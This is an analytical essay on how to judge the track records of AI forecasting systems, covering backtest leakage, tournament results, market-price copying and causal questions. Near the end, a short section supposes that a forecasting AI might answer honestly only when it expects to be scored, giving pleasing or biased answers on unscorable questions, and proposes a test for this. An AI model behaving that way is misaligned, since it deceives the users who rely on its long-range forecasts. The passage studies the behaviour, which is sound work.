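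A developer can instead use only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, but published cutoffs are unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that this could have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only events after the model's release. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a similar problem with dated facts about the US economy. Models could state many of these facts after first answering that they didn't know them. The paper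 recommends measuring where each model's knowledge ends.

Another common safeguard is to compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff, and to suspect leakage if scores are higher before it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is weak evidence either way. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have seen the outcomes in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model's knowledge goes stale, so its forecasts can get worse on later questions even if nothing has leaked. Equal scores don't rule out leakage either, because leakage may have raised scores on earlier questions that were harder.

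Even a little leakage can distort a score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that later happened, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If half-remembered news coverage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would have brought. The improvement is largest for outcomes that surprised people, because a forecaster without leaked information would have done badly on those.

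Zhang and Stadie prove that nobody can measure leakage from the scores alone. One way to detect it is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, since a model's general knowledge should fade gradually but its memory of outcomes should stop there. Another is to compare the model with one whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. In five models whose earlier scores had looked suspiciously good, these tests detected no significant leakage at the cutoffs examined. Some backtests may therefore be sound, but users can't tell which unless the developer has run tests like these.

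### Search results from the future

Most forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest also has to hide pages written after the chosen date. Developers often rely on search engines' date filters for this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with each search limited to pages from before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one returned page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

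Much of the leaked information comes from websites that update old pages or add links to newer stories. A search about North Korean missile launches returned a 2016 article with a link to news of a launch in December 2023. A search about NATO returned a page supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. Even an omission can reveal the answer. One question was whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that included no war.

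El Lahib and colleagues then gave an open-weight model from OpenAI either clean pages or pages that revealed the outcome or strongly hinted at it, for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with the clean pages, 0.108 with the leaky ones, and 0.244 with no pages, so the clean pages hardly helped. The leaky score shows a bad case, because the researchers had picked questions for which the search had found the answer. A developer who saw only the 0.108 might conclude that the system was excellent at research.

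Search engines can also leak information through how they rank genuinely old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecasting system that reads those results gets a hint that the institute will become important.

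Careful developers use several defences at once. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combines a date filter with a language model that removes pages whose content looks too recent, limits the dates that the system's other tools can access, and blocks the websites that published the answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that such filtering can itself make a system look more accurate than it is. If a newspaper published a misleading article and later corrected it, the filter removes the article, and the system avoids a mistake it might have made at the time. Saved copies of the web from before the cutoff date would be better, although a present-day search engine would still select among them using later information about which ones mattered.

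### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest can give away answers even if the model and the search results contain no information from after the question was asked. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that recognizes it is being backtested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. A developer can avoid it by using only questions whose outcome would be known by the test date, whichever way it turned out.

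Writing the questions afterwards from news reports creates a different problem, because newspapers report what happened more than what didn't. One such dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The dataset also includes altered versions of its questions with the opposite answers, but simple classifiers could still get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

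### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

The best-known claim based on a backtest came from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in September 2024. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on GPT-4o that searched for articles, listed reasons for and against an event, weighed them and gave a probability. On 177 past Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. The bot's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 87.7% of the questions and the crowd's for 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

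The gap in Brier scores was just as small. If the bot's score and the crowd's typically differed by 0.1 on a question, chance alone would move the average difference over 177 questions by about 0.0075, four times the bot's winning margin. The bot also won only after Platt scaling, without which it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had also been Platt scaled. The question is fair, though FutureSearch sells a competing system, which it discloses at the top of the critique.

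There were also signs of leakage. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, checked one of the developers' own examples, an Israeli attack on Iran. He searched Google for articles from before October 2023, and the first result, dated August 2022, included updates from April 2024. As far as he could tell from the bot's code, it would not have filtered the article out. Danny Halawi, who had led work on an earlier forecasting system, noticed that GPT-4o could report that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023. The developers had assumed that the model's knowledge cutoff was that month, and the speakership was the subject of a Metaculus question.

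Halawi then ran the developers' code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Both did worse than on the original 177 questions, so the new ones were probably harder. But the bot and the crowd faced the same questions, and the bot went from slightly ahead of the crowd to far behind it. Halawi's test was informal, and one reader wanted someone else to check it, but it did not support the developers' claim.

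FutureSearch also criticises a paper from that year that found a group of language models equivalent to a human crowd on 31 questions. The paper's test counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The crowd scored 0.19, so someone who answered 50% to every question, and scored 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent to it.

### Metaculus' live tournaments

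A live test on future events removes the risk that the system has already seen the answers. In FutureEval, its series of live tournaments, Metaculus compared the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions between January and May 2026. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus chose the bot team by results on questions the professionals didn't answer. This matters because, with 173 bots in the tournament, some of the top scorers on any set of questions will just have been lucky on those questions.

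Metaculus reports that the bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 80% and the bots gave it 79%, the bots would score about −1.25. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03 on 93 questions, which is like giving about 65% where the professionals gave 80%.

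That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the two teams are now equally good, because the interval is also consistent with bots that give about 76% where the professionals give 80%. In the four earlier tournaments, the bots made no steady progress against the professionals, who clearly won three of them, so one close result may overstate the improvement.

The bot team combined the forecasts of several competing developers, so a customer who buys one system also doesn't get the team's forecasts. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team. When everyone competed individually, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

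AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public that ended on September 5, 2026. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and that no AI had won the Cup before. The questions covered subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. The scoring also favoured software, because the most points went to whoever was closest to the truth for longest, and software can update every forecast whenever there is news, which most people don't have time to do. This advantage matters to a customer who wants constantly updated forecasts, but less to one who will ask a single question and then make a decision.

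A forecaster can also come first by gambling. Suppose that twenty questions all depend on who wins an even election race. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores 0 or 1, with equal probability. His average score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but half the time he beats the honest forecaster. If many forecasters gamble, some on each candidate, one of them will come first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning, not the chance that each was correct. They think it is unclear whether AI systems do this. Good placings in several separate tournaments would be better evidence of skill than one victory, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky every time.

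### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of the questions in each round are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The two halves count equally in the overall score.

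The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. The Institute thought this was significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while looking up a lot of data helps on dataset questions.

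"Statistically indistinguishable" here means the Institute tested for a difference in accuracy between each system and the superforecasters and could not rule out that they were equally accurate. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference that the test was too small to detect.

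The main objection is to the human baseline. The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, and the Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it would lose business if customers believed that AI was just as good. It also says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but it admits that the sample is small and has published no data that outsiders could check.

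The Institute had said much the same about the baseline, so the objection doesn't rest on Good Judgment alone. It cautions that the comparison grows less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence supports parity better than an AI lead. One such shift had already happened. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still did in April.

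The comparison with superforecasters may be unfair to AI in one respect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than most of the members' own forecasts. Cassi's system partly avoids this disadvantage by combining several models.

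The Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It also plans new dataset questions and quantile questions, in which forecasters give a range of values for a quantity instead of the probability of an event. The new human forecasts will answer the complaint that the baseline is old. Good Judgment expects the other flaws to remain, which they will if the superforecasters again work alone and forecast only once.

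### Why copying the market price scores well

For each market question, ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A prediction market's price can be read as a probability, so a system can submit it unchanged as its forecast. The Institute itself found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, and that the model submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

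This works because market prices are usually good forecasts. About half of ForecastBench's market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and copying those prices earns a nearly perfect score if the likelier outcome happens. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, analysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts from the benchmark and calculated what a forecaster that only copied market prices would score. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

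| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than a coin flip when they weren't given the market price. The price improved their forecasts, but they would have scored higher by copying it. Most of a respectable score on these questions can therefore come from the market. Such a score is weak evidence of how well a model will forecast a question that has no market, and users can look up the price for free when there is one.

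Cassi and the superforecasters both scored clearly above the copier. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and some mention the price in their written reasons. But only 57 of their market questions have resolved, so luck could account for part of their lead.

Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The analysis says this is the price the entries were shown, but the calculation seems to use the price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084, so an entry that exactly copied the price it was shown could count among the 442. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no better than the price they were shown, though this count doesn't account for luck.

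The correction is necessary because, in 527 tests at the usual threshold, about 13 entries would look significantly better than the market by chance even if all of them were exactly as good as the market. With the correction, an entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass on its own. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. Dominus argues that these two should not need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That seems right for the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited as its benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for topping the market rankings, probably with some help from luck. There is some evidence that Cassi adds information to the price, but it needs confirming on questions that resolve later.

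Dominus also found that published scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their forecasts had not changed, but the pool of resolved questions had become harder, and the published scale depends on the pool. Comparing a company's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore understate the company's relative performance, and the reverse comparison would overstate it.

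A system's forecast can resemble the market price without being copied from it, since two good forecasters will often agree. But some systems, by their own account, rely on markets. In a July 2026 backtest by the *Financial Times*, summarised by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but no better. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

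### Trading profits

A trader who copies the market price makes no money, so profits are evidence that a system's forecasts contain information missing from that price. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as a final test. Hindustan Times names two companies whose systems appear to have passed it. A developer at the startup Preseen, apparently the founder whom Alexander heard at the conference, turned $35 into $1.94 million, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch made 6% in about three months on a portfolio that started at $100,000.

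Preseen's result is hard, but not impossible, to explain by luck. Fair bets leave a gambler's expected wealth unchanged, so the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million with them is at most 35 in 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000. If 55,000 people kept staking everything they had until they either went broke or reached that sum, about one would succeed, and newspapers would report only that one. Few people bet like this, so some skill seems likely. But the story reached the public because the return was extraordinary, and Hindustan Times doesn't say how many bets produced it. Sixteen doublings in a row would be enough, whereas thousands of small profitable bets would be much stronger evidence of skill.

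The same applies to FutureSearch's smaller profit of about $6,000. Suppose it came from 100 bets of $1,000 each at even odds. The standard deviation of an unskilled trader's profit would be $10,000, so a profit of $6,000 would be unremarkable. If it came from 1,000 bets of $100, the standard deviation would be about $3,200, and luck would be a much less likely explanation.

A dishonest seller can manufacture a winning record. He opens 32 accounts and uses each to bet on a different combination of outcomes for the same five even-odds events. One account is certain to win all five bets, and he shows customers only that one. Honest companies' track records can mislead in the same way, though less severely, if the companies that forecast badly stop publishing their results or close down.

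Profits also don't show that a system's probabilities are right. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance of an event, the system forecasts 90%, and the real chance is 60%. The system pays 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, and makes 10 cents on average. To profit, it only had to be right that the price was too low. But a customer who relies on such forecasts will find that the event doesn't happen about four times in ten, rather than the one in ten she expected.

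### What to ask of a published record

A buyer should first establish whether the system made its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. If the record comes from a backtest, she should ask when the developer released the underlying language model, whether all the questions resolved after that, and how the developer kept pages published after the simulated forecast date out of the search results. A developer who has estimated how much leakage improved the score should publish the estimate and its assumptions.

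A buyer should ask for the full list of questions, including any that the system skipped. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, FutureSearch's bot had an average score high enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus placed it 41st because it ranks bots by total score, to reward those that answer more questions. The bot may be very good, or it may have been lucky on those 51. ForecastBench is stricter, requiring a system to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard and counting any missing answer as a forecast of 50%.

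A backtest is also less reliable if the developer tried many versions and reported only the best. Suppose someone backtests 100 equally good versions of a system on 177 questions, and chance moves each version's average score by about 0.0075, as in the FiveThirtyNine example. If these errors are independent, the best version will look about 0.019 better than it really is, ten times FiveThirtyNine's margin over the crowd. Developers can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on new questions and publishing that result whatever it is.

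A track record should include a rival's score on the same questions at the same time. If there was a market on those questions, the most useful figure is how much the system improved on the market price. If the developer recalibrated the system's forecasts, it should recalibrate the rival's in the same way. For trading records, a buyer should ask for the results of every account the company has run, with the number and size of the bets.

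A company that charges for forecasts can afford to enter a live tournament, and a buyer can reasonably ask to see all of its results, though sellers may object that live testing is slow or expensive. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, told reporters that it had taken him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

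## Whether accuracy carries over to questions nobody can score

A system's good record on resolved questions is a reason to trust its forecast about 2040 only if the new question resembles the resolved ones in whatever makes a question hard to forecast. Often it doesn't, because resolved questions are an unusual sample. Someone had to word them precisely, and their answers had to arrive soon. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are skewed towards those with the shortest time horizons and those that software generated from databases.

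Scott Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His own movement had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside the range that AI forecasters are probably good at. He admits in Astral Codex Ten that this looks bad, since he had just complained that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts. He may still be right about the question, but a user can make the same objection to any unwelcome forecast, so it is better to decide which kinds of question a system can handle before seeing its answer.

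### Long horizons

Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead the event is, and skill only slows the decline. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. A question about 2040 is 17 times as far away as 300 days.

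AI systems' success on short-range questions may also depend on advantages that shrink as forecasts reach further ahead. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, describes how the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one tournament question and, for another, monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Such research is very useful for forecasting next month, but a system can't look up how many people will use nasal sprays in 2040. The newsletter argues that AI has worse judgement than people do but can often replace judgement with research and historical base rates. If so, AI should lose some of its advantage on questions where there is less to look up.

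The best evidence about much longer horizons comes from human forecasters. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022.

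The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They compared the forecasters with a simple rule that gave every country the same probability, namely the share of countries for which the event later happened. The rule had the benefit of hindsight, since nobody in 1988 could have known that share. These are the average Brier scores:

| Horizon | Nuclear weapons: rule | Nuclear weapons: forecasters | Borders: rule | Borders: forecasters |
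|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The forecasters still clearly beat the rule on nuclear weapons after 25 years, and specialists did better still, scoring 0.05. On average, the specialists gave a 72% chance to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and a 9% chance to those that didn't. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and the forecasters' advantage over the rule shrank from about a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25. Tetlock and colleagues note that accuracy fell faster on the subject where specialists had no advantage even at short range. This pattern might help a user guess which long-range forecasts to trust, but it was found in only two subjects.

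The nuclear result is also based on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the last two are counted twice because both groups of forecasters answered questions about them. Tetlock and colleagues say that whatever predictability they found came from easy questions about a calm period of history.

Their forecasts of nuclear war show how much luck can matter. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). The specialists' better record is also little help with the more distant future, because the two groups gave nearly the same chance of nuclear use within 100 years, 40% for the specialists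 and 42% for the others.

Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risks build up. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, independently of the others, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters whose five-year estimate was 10% or more gave estimates for longer periods that were below what this formula implies. A forecaster with an excellent short-range record could make the same mistake, and that record would not reveal it.

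There is no equivalent study of AI systems. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it for forecasts. Li and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, so researchers would probably have to train one only on old documents. Even then, they would lack the answers to some questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that an agency may measure a statistic reliably when someone makes a forecast but no longer do so when the forecast falls due.

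### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, for instance a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand conditional questions. He gives no figures, and newer models may well do better. Institute researchers he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person, but they are working on an experiment to measure this.

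Good evidence is scarce partly because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of happening, a tester who needs 84 resolved forecasts to tell a 70% rate from a 60% one would have to collect about 840.

Companies sell conditional forecasts anyway. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for customers, explains that the system gives one probability for the case where the condition holds and another for the case where it doesn't. If the two are nearly the same, the guide tells users to conclude that the condition has no bearing on the outcome. But the system may have failed to work out what the condition would change. The opposite error is also possible. The Institute's researchers told Alexander that if you ask an AI to pretend it expects very fast AI progress, it raises its estimates on all AI-related questions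 without working out the implications. Users therefore can't tell from the gap between the two probabilities whether the system has worked out what the condition implies.

### Causal questions and the Freeciv experiment

Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may mislead someone who wants to know whether one event causes another. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory in the 2026 elections would be bad for the economy in 2027. If voters turn against the Republicans because the economy is weak, Democratic victories will tend to come when the economy is already weak, and it may stay weak whoever wins.

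The difference can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely scenarios, the economy is weak before the election in 50 and strong in the other 50. Democrats win in 40 of the weak cases and 20 of the strong ones. A weak economy leads to a recession 60% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, regardless of who wins. Then 26 of the 60 Democratic victories come before a recession (24 in weak economies and 2 in strong ones), compared with 9 of the 40 Republican victories. A system could correctly forecast a 43% chance of recession if the Democrats win and 23% if the Republicans do, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

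A forecaster can correct for this by comparing cases that were alike before the election. If the economy was weak, the chance of a recession is 60% whoever wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Many other circumstances also matter, and ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast separately but feasible for an AI. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. If the system leaves out an important circumstance, its answer will still mix up cause and coincidence. It also has to leave out anything the election itself would change. For example, holding the winner's tax policy constant would hide one of the main ways an election could affect the economy.

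A causal question might ask how the effects of an election would differ depending on which party won. Nobody can check the answer by waiting, because only one party will win. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game modelled on the Civilization series. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives forecasters a report on the current state of a game, asks them about its future, then continues the game and scores their forecasts. The benchmark can also create a second version of the same game with one change, which allows it to score causal questions.

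Suppose the question is whether giving one civilization gunpowder would help it capture its neighbour's capital within 50 turns. Researchers could load the saved game and play it 1,000 times unchanged and 1,000 times with the gunpowder. If the civilization captures the capital in 200 of the unchanged games and 350 of the gunpowder games, gunpowder raises the chance by 15 percentage points, give or take about four. The conditional question is how likely the civilization is to capture the capital if it discovers gunpowder by itself, and researchers could answer it by looking only at the unchanged games in which that happens. The civilization might win more often in those games, partly because one that makes discoveries quickly is probably strong in other ways. Researchers could ask a system both questions to test whether it distinguishes the effect of gunpowder from this correlation.

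Replaying the game also lets researchers check a single probability, such as 7%, against 1,000 outcomes instead of one. Tetlock and colleagues recommend simulations because history runs only once, so nobody can find out whether the world was lucky to avoid a nuclear war. Lee and colleagues add that a simulated world can supply rare events and questions at any time horizon.

Applying the results to elections still means assuming that accuracy carries over, this time from a game to the real world. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast, but he sees no obvious reason why the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should be different there. They might differ because the benchmark gives the system a tidy summary of the game, whereas a system forecasting an election has to identify the relevant circumstances itself. A good result in Freeciv would therefore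 be only mildly reassuring, but a bad one would be a strong reason not to trust the system's causal forecasts about anything more complicated.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Short-range forecasts of AI progress can be scored, and they have done badly. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. He counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year.

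Some of the experts he consulted don't think anything is wrong. Even a well-calibrated forecaster sees some unlikely events happen, and progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others. If ten events were independent and each had a 5% chance, the probability of all ten happening would be about one in ten trillion. If they all depended on a single breakthrough with a 5% chance, the probability would be one in 20. On this view, forecasters made one mistake about 2022 to 2026, which is little evidence of how they will do in future.

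Other experts think the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for present circumstances. People who reason from a big idea usually do worse. But the big idea that AI models improve predictably with more computing power and data has been very successful, and a forecaster who relied on history would have given it too little weight.

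The failures are hard to treat as one mistake, mainly because forecasters had a chance to learn each year. Someone who adjusts properly after being too pessimistic should be roughly as likely to be too optimistic the next time, so the chance of five misses in the same direction would be about 1 in 32. This is only modest evidence that the method is at fault, and a list of famous failures leaves out the forecasts that were about right. Scoring all the forecasts about AI made in those years would be a better test, and it would have to cover many more questions than Metaculus' 64.

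Asking better forecasters hasn't settled how large existential risks are. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together superforecasters and specialists in threats to humanity. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups held discussions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other to change its views much.

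Mistakes about AI progress could also distort forecasts on other subjects. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that colds would halve by 2040, with the explanation that this would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose the chance of halving colds is 40% with such an acceleration and 3% without it. The overall chance is then about 7% if the acceleration has a 10% chance of happening, and about 18% if it has a 40% chance. A user who agreed with everything the system found out about viruses and nasal sprays could therefore still have good reason to reject its forecast.

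### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect the events they describe. If doctors withhold treatment from a patient because a program predicted she was unlikely to survive, she may die as a result, and the program will seem to have been right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a program can harm patients this way and still look accurate.

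In one hypothetical case, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a program to predict who will survive six months, and decides to treat only the patients with the best chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse chances, so they no longer get treated. But radiotherapy would have helped these patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

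Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the first group, 60 would survive six months whether or not they had radiotherapy. In the second, 40 would survive with it and 20 without it. The program learned from past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, so it forecasts a 60% chance of survival for the first group and 40% for the second.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
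|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, and both of the program's scores improve. AUC, the measure of discrimination, rises because the policy widens the difference between the two groups of patients. A calibration check would show that only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survived. But a developer might conclude that the forecasts were too high and recalibrate the program to give those patients a 20% forecast. The program would then be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.20, and the hospital would seem to have even stronger grounds for withholding treatment.

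Good calibration wouldn't show that the program was useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case like this one, that if a program is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it hasn't changed patients' outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as before, or their changes to treatment don't affect outcomes.

Conversely, a useful warning can look false because people act on it. Suppose a program predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for 100 people and a 10% risk for another 100, and both figures are right. Doctors give the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 10%. This prevents 20 heart attacks, but both groups now have them equally often. The program's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and a hospital that judged it by accuracy might stop using it.

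A hospital can ask whether patients do better when doctors have the forecasts, rather than whether the forecasts came true. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the most reliable way is to give the program to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients with those of caregivers who don't have it. This works if there are many patients, but nobody can run such an experiment on a single election or a 14-year research project.

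Two different forecasts can both be accurate when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose donors will fund a project only if its forecast chance of success is at least 10%, and that it has a 12% chance with their money and a 5% chance without it. If a system forecasts 12%, the donors fund the project and the chance is 12%. If it forecasts 5%, they don't, and the chance is 5%. A system rewarded for low Brier scores would do better to forecast 5%, because failure is then more predictable and the system's expected score is 0.05 instead of 0.11. The donors would learn more from a causal forecast that gave both probabilities.

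### Answers that nobody will score

A system might also forecast honestly only when it expects someone to score its answer. Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but a forecasting system would hardly need that ability, because the date in a question usually shows whether anyone can score the answer soon. Training could produce this behaviour without any intent to deceive if it rewards accuracy on questions that resolve and pleasing answers on the rest, such as questions about 2040. A developer or a government could also deliberately bias the forecasts that nobody can check, and the system's track record would look just as good. Whether any current system behaves this way is an open question. A tester could investigate by asking questions that look impossible to score but whose answers the tester will learn, and comparing the results with those on ordinary questions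 of similar difficulty.

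## Checking forecasts for logical consistency

A user can find some mistakes in a forecast about 2040 without waiting for the outcome. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Anyone who wins by at least five points also wins by at least one, so the second chance can't be higher than the first. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, whatever the election result.

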